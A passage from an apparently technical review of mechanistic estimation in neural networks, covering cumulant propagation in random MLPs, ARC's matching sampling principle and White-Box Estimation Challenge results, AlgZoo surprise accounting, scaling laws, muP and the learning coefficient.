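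The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. For three variables with mean zero, the third cumulant is the average of their product, E[XYZ]. It measures dependence among the three that their covariances don't capture. For example, let X and Y be independent random signs and let Z = XY. Every pair is uncorrelated, but the product XYZ is always 1, so the third cumulant is 1. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. The algorithm treats every cumulant above a chosen order K as zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

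The inputs have means of zero, variances of 1 and all other cumulants equal to zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W introduces no new error. If the activations have means μ and covariances Σ, the sums entering the next layer have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. Third cumulants transform in the same way with three copies of W, and so on for higher cumulants.

The activation function is harder because it bends the distribution. The algorithm expands it in Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. Under a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so each captures a separate part of the function. For ReLU the expansion begins

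ReLU(z) = 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The first coefficient is the mean of ReLU(z) when z is Gaussian. If z has mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0 and fourth cumulant 1, the last term shown lowers the mean of ReLU(z) by 0.017. In general, the algorithm expands the function separately for each neuron, around a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance.

The expansion also gives covariances. If two neurons receive standard Gaussian sums with correlation r, the covariance of their activations is

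0.25r + 0.080r² + 0.0066r⁴ + …

This is the function that governs how the similarity of two inputs changes with depth in an infinitely wide random network, minus the part due to the average activation. In that setting, r measures the similarity of two inputs across many neurons, while here it measures the similarity of two neurons across many inputs.

### When the same neuron appears twice

In a random network of width 256, two different neurons in the first layer typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 0.06. The first term of the series is then about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003, so the algorithm can stop after the first term. Stopping there is more accurate in wider networks.

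A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so r = 1 at any width. The first term gives 0.25, but the variance of ReLU(z) is 0.34, so using only that term would underestimate every variance by more than a quarter. These errors would not cancel in the next layer, because it multiplies each variance by a squared weight, which is never negative. The same problem affects any higher cumulant in which one neuron appears more than once.

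Wu and colleagues solve this by expanding powers of the activation function as well. To get a variance, they calculate the mean of ReLU(z)² directly, which is 0.5, and subtract the square of ReLU(z)'s mean, which is 0.16. This takes only an integral over one variable. When K is odd, they also track the sum of certain repeated entries of the next order. For K = 1, this is the sum of all the variances. Without these two corrections, the algorithm's error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

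For K = 2, the whole activation step fits in three lines. Let Y be a Gaussian variable with the mean and variance of neuron i's summed input, and let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance between the summed inputs of neurons i and j. Then

new mean of neuron i = E[φ(Y)],

new variance of neuron i = E[φ(Y)²] − E[φ(Y)]²,

new covariance of neurons i and j = Σᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ.

Here cᵢ is the average slope of φ at neuron i. For ReLU, it is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. The algorithm alternates this step with the matrix step until it reaches the output, then returns the output's mean. Wu and colleagues trace similar formulas for means and covariances back at least to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999. Their own contribution is to extend the formulas to any order and analyse the error.

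### A small case by hand

Let x be a standard Gaussian input and let two hidden units both compute ReLU(x). Each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The next unit computes the ReLU of their difference. The two units are always equal, so the true output is 0 for every input.

If we assume the two units are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68, so its standard deviation is 0.83. If we also treat the difference as Gaussian, its mean after ReLU is 0.40 × 0.83, or about 0.33. Most of the error in this estimate comes from assuming independence. The mean for two independent units would be 0.28, and the Gaussian approximation adds the other 0.05.

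Tracking the covariance corrects the estimate. The covariance of the two units is also 0.34, so the variance of their difference is 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0, and the estimated output is 0. But this requires the exact covariance. The table shows what happens if we calculate it from only the first few terms of the series, with r = 1.

| Terms kept in the covariance | Covariance of the two units | Variance of the difference | Estimated mean output |
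|---|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | 0 | 0.682 | 0.33 |
| r | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.17 |
| r and r² | 0.330 | 0.023 | 0.06 |
| r, r² and r⁴ | 0.336 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.341 | 0 | 0 |

The K = 2 algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps only the first term for pairs of different neurons, so it would return 0.17. Dropping the later terms hardly matters in a wide random network, where two neurons almost never compute the same thing. It could matter a great deal after training, because in the mean-field theories and in the networks that learned modular addition, many neurons compute nearly the same thing and their activations are strongly correlated.

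### What the theorems guarantee

For random weights and a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order. The table compares the computation this method and sampling need to reach that error. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs of the network, and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer. Constant factors are left out.

| Highest order K | Squared error | Cost of the algorithm | Cost of sampling |
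|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3, basic version | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n⁵ |
| 3, factorised version | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |

The factorised version uses the regular structure of the third cumulants. At width 256 there are 16.8 million of them, ignoring symmetry, but the algorithm can build them from a number of stored values that grows only as n². This saves a factor of n at every order from the third upwards without changing the estimate.

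Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about these algorithms, both assuming independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The target error, e, may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. They first prove that the basic version reaches a mean squared error of order e² in time of order n²/e², the same as sampling. They then prove that if e² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised version reaches this error in time of order n/e², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

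These bounds are less favourable than the figures in the table because the target error may be slightly smaller than one order can achieve, so the algorithm has to use the next. For example, if the target squared error is slightly below 1/n², the second order is not enough, and the factorised third order takes n³ operations, which is about n/e².

These bounds are averages over random weights, so the error on a trained network could still be large. Sampling avoids this problem because its error bound holds for any network whose outputs have limited variance. The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but Wu and colleagues expect them to extend to ReLU and used it in most of their experiments.

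Depth is another limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most of order (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. Sampling error, measured the same way, does not grow with depth. The same ratio of depth to width controls how far random networks depart from the infinite-width limit. The theorems also don't cover a network of fixed width when the required error goes to zero. At small widths, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

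### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that something similar holds far beyond random networks. Its 2025 *ARC progress update* states this hope as the matching sampling principle. For every architecture there should be a mechanistic estimation algorithm, and for every setting of the weights an explanation at most about as long as the weights. Given the explanation and the time that sampling would need for some number of runs, the algorithm should be at least as accurate as sampling.

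As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context. The explanation must be fixed before a context is chosen at random, and the algorithm must then estimate the network's average output for that context. With many possible contexts, a list of answers would be too long, so the explanation has to describe something that helps with all of them.

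The argument for the principle is that a surprising average must have a cause, which an explanation can point out. Suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the outputs for the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs were unrelated, chance could not produce so large a gap, so there must be a reason. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can point out the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies the ten bits, and the algorithm checks all 1,024 cases. If it had time for only 512, it would check those and guess one half for the rest, which is still slightly better than sampling.

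ARC aims only to match sampling because some of a network's behaviour may have no structure to exploit. An algorithm that matches sampling even without such structure should do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of it. The gains should be largest when the algorithm estimates low probabilities, where sampling is weakest.

This is a conjecture, which Wu and colleagues call bold. It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. It also assumes that every large surprise has a discoverable reason, and ARC has developed this assumption into a separate no-coincidence conjecture. The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems. Besides random networks, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random half-spaces, logical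 formulas and matrices. These cases need no explanation, so they don't test the hardest part of the principle.

### Trained networks and advice

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan for trained networks to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because training starts from them. The inductive step would update the estimation method after each training step, so it stays accurate as the network acquires structure.

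An update is necessary because training can make particular high-order cumulants large. Take the earlier random signs X, Y and Z = XY, and let a unit compute ReLU(X + Y + Z − 2). The sum X + Y + Z is 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest, so the mean output is 0.25. Three independent signs would give 0.125. A Gaussian with the correct means and covariances gives 0.11. It misses the relationship between the signs because their covariances are the same as those of independent signs. The relationship appears only in the third cumulant. A layer of width 10,000 has a trillion third cumulants, far too many to track individually, and training could equally produce a relationship that appears only in the tenth.

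Advice is extra information that specifies which parts of the structure the algorithm should take into account. In its simplest form, from the 2022 paper, it is a list of the covariances or higher cumulants to track, with all others set to zero. This can produce impossible results. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and that the list omits the covariance of X with Z. Setting it to zero gives an average of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², although a square cannot be negative. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient default that avoids the problem.

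For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected because it reduces the error, and a random part. The algorithm could treat the random part much as it treats an untrained network. In Vaintrob's picture of neurons with jobs, the average weight between two jobs is the structured part and the differences between individual neurons are the random part. If a dense network worked this way, a list of its jobs would be natural advice to give the algorithm, and the macro-variables of mean-field theory would go directly into the estimate for that network.

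ARC's more general idea is to describe the structure as a compression of the weights. The advice would specify a distribution of weights from which the trained network looks like a typical random draw. In ARC's example, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce the entire network of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human games. But running the short program means repeating the training, so ARC considers adding longer programs that run faster. ARC doubts that compressing the weights is always the right approach, because a network might first pass its weights through a function that is practically impossible to invert. The relevant structure would then be in the function's output.

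The plan is to collect the advice during training instead of searching for it in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless, but someone who watched the structure form would not face the same obstacle. In the corresponding version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training with similar resources and produces the explanation. If it took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

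The estimation algorithm does not have to verify the advice. ARC argues that some true advice cannot be verified without a lot of computation, for instance that training tried many random networks and kept an unusually unlucky one. The accuracy guarantee would instead come from a proof about the whole procedure, including the algorithm that writes the advice. The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, since only the algorithm has to use it.

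The theorems assume Gaussian inputs, but no formula describes the questions that people put to a language model. ARC would allow sampling to estimate the distribution of inputs, because nobody has optimised the world's data to deceive the auditor. The auditor would estimate the distribution from real examples, then calculate the network's average output from its weights. In the simplest case, where the inputs follow a Gaussian with an unknown mean, this is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same examples.

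By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even there. The advice would consist of tables of Hermite coefficients for the whole network, which ARC believes an algorithm can learn during training. ARC still needs a way to sum an infinite series built from these tables quickly enough to compete with sampling. For the broader task of finding structure and turning it into advice, ARC says it does not fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

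## Tests of mechanistic estimates against sampling

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes how ARC reorganised its research around outperforming sampling, a more concrete goal than its earlier ones. Mechanistic estimates now beat sampling on random networks that are wide and not too deep. For networks trained on a full task, ARC has matched sampling only on toy examples with at most 32 weights.

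### Random networks with up to 12 hidden layers

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on random ReLU networks that were 4 to 256 neurons wide and had 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied the highest order K from 1 to 4 and averaged the squared error over all outputs and five sets of random weights. To get nearly exact answers for comparison, they ran the networks on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They divided each squared error by the variance of the network's output. In these units, sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of exactly 1/N, so the expected error of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic is easy to calculate.

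The gain in the table below is the squared error of sampling divided by that of the algorithm when both use the same amount of compute. The last two columns are rough estimates for L hidden layers of width n. They combine the algorithm's conjectured squared error, (L/n)ᴷ, with the compute used by its factorised version, which grows as L²nᴷ for K ≥ 3. One run of the network takes about Ln² operations, so the same compute allows about Lnᴷ⁻² sampling runs. The algorithm's gain should therefore be about n²/Lᴷ⁺¹, ignoring constant factors.

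| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Measured gain | Rough formula, K = 3 | Rough formula, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 | 256 | 64 |
| 8 | below 1 for K = 4 | 16 | 2 |

The formula's predictions are too optimistic, but their trend is right. Each additional order carries a further penalty of a factor of L, which explains why the highest order is the first to do worse than sampling as the network gets deeper. At a fixed depth, a wider network would restore the advantage. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling over computing budgets that span seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard refinement of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

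The squared error fell as 1/nᴷ in wide networks, as the theory predicts. Removing the two corrections for repeated neurons stopped this improvement. Networks with tanh or GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) activations gave similar results.

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. In the existing code, most of the running time goes to operations that make up a small fraction of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. The counts also leave out redundant operations that the code still performs because it does not exploit the symmetry of the cumulants. For now, the savings in practice are smaller than those in the table.

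Wu and colleagues also used the algorithm for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, and the student had width 8. At each step, the algorithm used only the weights to estimate the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and gradient descent adjusted the student to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs with similar computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student's weights stop being random.

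### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a public competition to improve on these algorithms. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, they did so because the existing methods break down as networks get deeper and ARC was very confident that better ones exist. ARC also strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

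An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron over Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd multiplies the squared error in the last layer by the share of the computing budget the program used, and the lowest score wins. In the later rounds, any share below a tenth counted as a tenth. A program that exceeds the budget is scored as if it had returned zero for every neuron. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. A final run on unseen networks decides the prizes, but the scores below come from the public leaderboards and participants' reports.

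The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of width 256. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers, with a compute budget large enough for about 65,000 runs of the network (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Plain sampling is a convenient reference because, above the minimum share, its score is the same however many runs it makes. Ten times as many runs use ten times as much compute and cut the squared error to a tenth. The table lists some Phase 1 scores from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of the published write-ups, compiled with the help of a language model.

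| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Keenan Pepper | no sampling | 195 |
| Team Puffi, second method | no sampling | 165 |
| Reference | plain sampling | 65 |
| Kellen Heraty | fixed grid of inputs | 9.7 |
| Team Puffi, main entry | fixed grid with an analytic correction | 9.1 |
| Leader after the final rescoring | unpublished | 1.8 |

The organisers confirm in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. Four teams independently built the same grid of 66,048 input directions. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so only the input's direction needs sampling, and its length contributes a known factor. The grid consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites, and any two directions from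 different sets have a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. In Team Puffi's comparison, random inputs gave 2.4 times the squared error of a grid with 128 of these sets.

Heraty used the Gaussian-process kernel of an infinitely wide network with 32 layers to prove that such a grid is nearly the best possible. No fixed set of the same number of directions, all with positive weights, can reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%. Theory about averages over random networks thus helped to justify a method for estimating averages over inputs. Heraty's entry also saved computation by skipping neurons that were hardly ever active. With less than half of the budget, it had about a third of the squared error that plain sampling has with the whole budget.

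Team Puffi's main entry in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* combines the two approaches. It runs the grid through the network and separately calculates the average activations at layer 9 from the weights. The difference between the two averages is mostly error from the grid. A fitted formula predicts the resulting error at the last layer, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. According to jamesrahenry, this correction reduced the squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Most of the accuracy therefore came from running the network.

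It is unclear whether this holds for the strongest entries. Two scores far below all the others disappeared in the final rescoring, and the remaining leader has not published a method. Before the adjustment for computation, its squared error was about a fifth of that of the grid entries, which suggests that it uses a different method. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that the digest updates, warns that the published methods are a heavily selected sample. One participant counted 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* explain that its separate prizes for ideas also favour mechanistic methods, which gives the inventors of such methods an extra reason to publish.

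### Why depth favours sampling

Both sampling-free entries in the table scored worse than plain sampling. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) trained a program to carry means, second moments and part of the third cumulants through all 32 layers. Team Puffi's second method extended the K = 3 algorithm by reconstructing the fourth cumulants in each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances. The reconstruction cut the squared error by 77%, but the fixed grid was still 7.9 times as accurate on the same networks.

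Errors in a mechanistic estimate build up because each layer's calculation starts from the approximate result of the previous one. jamesrahenry reports that one participant found about 95% of the error at a given layer came from earlier layers. In Team Puffi's measurements, the error grew as depth to the power 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4, close to the powers of 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues conjectured. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the K = 4 error by about 17. Sampling avoids this build-up because it runs every input through the real network.

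Another participant's experiment suggests that the aggregate description is less of a problem than calculating it. The participant gave a mechanistic algorithm the true means and covariances at every layer, which it would normally have to estimate. With these, the algorithm would have scored 5.5 in the units of the table, ahead of both grid entries. The means and covariances contain enough information for a good answer, but nobody has published a way to calculate them accurately enough through 32 layers of width 256.

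jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling, using equal compute, at five widths and seven depths. The analytic method stayed ahead to greater depths in wider networks. Sampling overtook it before 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. The two methods were about equal at the network size used in Phase 1.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The rough formula for K = 3 gives a gain of 1/16 for the Phase 1 networks and 16 for these. *Everything we tried*, by the participant 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September and used no sampling. ARC's factorised K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reorganised the calculation and compressed older terms until it fitted into a quarter of the budget. The entry scored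 0.54 in units of 10⁻⁸, compared with about 120 for pure sampling, a roughly 200-fold advantage. Attempts to improve the result by adding samples failed.

A large part of this accuracy came from a new macro-variable. Tracking the fourth cumulants properly would have used nearly the whole budget. 504aldo found that the part the algorithm needed was nearly proportional to the covariances, so one number per layer could replace a table of about a million entries, except for its diagonal, which still had to be exact. The squared error was 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ without this part, 2.23 × 10⁻⁸ with one number per layer and 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ with the full calculation, so the single number gave about 90% of the benefit. Nobody has explained why the proportionality holds, and the per-layer numbers were fitted to eight random networks of this size. When another participant tested the rule on a different part of the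 fourth cumulants, it was nearly exact in the first layer but had almost no predictive value by the fifteenth.

The leading entries in September were even more accurate and used only about 15% of the budget, by methods that 504aldo could not identify. The comparison with sampling does not depend on them. An algorithm that only analyzes the weights beats pure sampling by a wide margin at 16 layers and width 1,024, but the published algorithms of this kind do not at 32 layers and width 256. Phase 1 does not refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm, not the best one participants would find in a few months.

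### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

ARC's matching sampling principle is that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can always do strictly better. They summed the squared errors as the computing budget grows. For sampling, the squared errors after one, two and three runs are in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the sum grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its error to fall slightly faster than that of sampling.

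Hilton and colleagues found such estimators for several problems, including the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. The covariance result holds even in the worst case. However, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, proving that such a speed-up is not always possible. A theory that covers every network therefore cannot guarantee the speed-up for each one. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that estimators match sampling.

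### Surprise accounting and the smallest trained networks

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which take in one number x at a time and update the activations h of their hidden neurons by the rule

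new h = ReLU(Wh + wx).

The weights W and w are the same at every step. After the last number, another table of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

ARC treats a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation of why the network performs well. Without any analysis, the estimate for a choice among ten positions would be 10%. One way to judge a better estimate is to compare its squared error with that of sampling using the same amount of compute. The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much the explanation leaves to luck. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss.

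The total has two parts. The first comes from checks within the explanation that could have turned out differently. For example, checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because it could as easily have been negative. The second is how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For instance, picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks is 40 bits of optimisation, which could account for a total of up to 40 bits. The optimisation can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

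| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, and ARC's hand-built network finds it with two neurons. After the network processes both numbers, one neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first minus the second is x₁ − x₀, which is the score for position 0. The score for position 1 is the negative of this, so position 0 has the higher score exactly when x₀ is smaller.

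The trained 10-weight network does nearly the same. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions of the plane the input lies in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer switches, so the coefficients there should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the network's switching line away from the correct one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The network gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. These are about one in 13,000 of all inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. Confirming such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

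Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions takes 4 bits, and finding them equal to within one part in 2,048 in the other two regions takes 22, for a total of about 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation that training provided, since making the coefficients so nearly equal probably required that optimisation.

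Checking each region separately would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the total surprise from the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network.

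### The network with 432 weights

For the largest of the three networks, ARC began with a circuit analysis and found five neurons that compute recognisable quantities. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three each hold a maximum minus the latest number. One takes the maximum over all the numbers, and the other two each leave out one recent number.

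Suppose the first three numbers are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9. The neuron that includes all of them holds 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The neuron that leaves out the second-to-last number, 1.2, holds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The two values differ only because the omitted number was the largest, which leaves the second-largest as the maximum. ARC's hand-built network extends this idea to all ten positions.

The five neurons have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built version. Treating small weights as zero also introduces errors that grow as the neurons become more complex, and ARC had no way to control them. ARC therefore has a partial circuit explanation but no adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy.

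Sampling is hard to match even for this network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 100 runs take fewer than 300,000 and typically estimate the accuracy to within about two percentage points. ARC's open challenge is to find a mechanistic method that is as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough. When it announced the contest in May 2026, it still described such methods as challenging to design even for tiny trained networks.

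### Why success on random networks does not carry over

The 432-weight network violates the assumptions behind cumulant propagation in several ways. For example, the algorithm relies on weak correlations between neurons, but the two neurons in the last example hold nearly the same value unless the second-to-last number is the largest. After ten numbers, that happens in about a tenth of sequences. These rare differences help the network find the answer, and an approximation designed for weakly correlated neurons can easily lose them.

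The network is also narrow for its depth. Processing ten numbers is like passing through ten layers, so the ratio of depth to width is 10/16, or about 0.6. At that ratio, the conjectured squared error (L/n)ᴷ would be about 0.15 for K = 4, even if the weights were random and independent. They are neither, since training chose them and every step uses the same ones. Averages over neurons are also unreliable, because there are only 16 neurons and several have specialised roles. A mean-field theory therefore doesn't suit this network, which is also too dense for ARC's circuit analysis.

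A much wider trained network would avoid the problem of size but not the others. The best contest entries also had an advantage that an auditor would lack. Every test network was drawn at random from the same known distribution, so participants could generate as many similar networks as they liked and tune their methods on them, as Pepper did with about 500,000 and 504aldo with eight. An auditor could train more networks from different random starting points, but for a large model each would take as much computation as the original, and a constant fitted to them might still be wrong for the model being audited.

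## Aggregate laws measured in language models

No mechanistic method can yet estimate the average behaviour of a large trained network from its weights. Researchers have instead measured aggregate quantities in language models during and after training and looked for laws that connect them. Some of these laws come from theory, while others are curves fitted to experiments.

### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. The average loss on unseen text is the field's most widely used macro-variable. Within one family of architectures, it follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and network size.

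Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known version of the law in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406/P^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where P is the number of parameters (adjustable values such as weights) and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable the text would remain for a perfect model. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same computation, and the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

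The constants are less certain than the prediction suggests. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data reconstructed from the same experiments, they got 1.82 for the constant term and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the power laws, including the dimension of the data and power laws in the structure of the task, but they know of no framework that reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings. Huang and Deng also consider the mechanism unsettled. The fixed-feature theory derives a power law from the eigenvalues of a kernel, but it assumes an infinitely wide network, so it cannot explain how the loss depends on the network's size.

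A smooth loss curve gives little information about particular abilities, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5, the overall loss falls by only 0.0045. Small improvements in accuracy per step can also have large effects on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error in 35% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time does so in 90% of attempts.

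The loss curve can be smooth even when every ability appears suddenly. In an explanation that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model learns separate skills in order of how often the text requires them, and the k-th skill's frequency is proportional to k^−(1+α). After the model learns K skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to K^−α, which is a power law. The scaling law would then hold, but it would not be enough to identify which skills the model has learned.

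### Learning rates that transfer across widths

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Trying many values on a full-size language model takes a lot of computation. With the maximal update parameterisation (muP), developers can find the best value on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. muP comes from Yang and Hu's theory of infinitely wide networks that learn features.

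A neuron with N inputs of typical size 1 starts with weights that have random signs and sizes of about 1/√N, so their contributions mostly cancel and the neuron's sum has a typical size of 1. Adam, a standard training algorithm for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate s at every step. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their contributions add up to about sN instead of mostly canceling. With s = 0.0001, one step moves the sum by about 0.03 when N is 256 and by about 0.4 when N is 4,096.

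muP removes this dependence by making the learning rate of such weights proportional to 1/N. The weights that read the input tokens need no such correction, because a wider network does not give them more inputs. A single learning rate for all layers therefore cannot have the same effect at every width. muP also scales down the output layer, as in the mean-field limit. The theory provides the power of the width for each layer, and experiments on a small model provide the remaining constant.

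Yang, Hu and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text, in an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce. The best learning rate fell as width grew under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under muP. In the same work, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the full training run.

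The theory does not guarantee this success, because it describes what happens as width goes to infinity while the amount of training stays fixed. Language models have widths in the thousands and may train on trillions of tokens. The success is probably partly because a small error in the learning rate does little harm. Near the best value, the loss rises with the square of the error. If the narrow model's best value is off by an amount proportional to 1/N, the loss rises by an amount proportional to 1/N².

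Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that a few statistics of the network's spectra roughly determine the best learning rate, and that these statistics converge quickly as the network gets wider. The best learning rate can therefore stay nearly constant even as wider networks keep performing better. The right way to scale with depth is less settled. Theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root, and the two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions.

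### The learning coefficient

Loss and learning rate are weak evidence of what a network has learned. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, adds a measure of how tightly the data constrain the weights, called the learning coefficient, λ. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. A smaller λ means a simpler solution.

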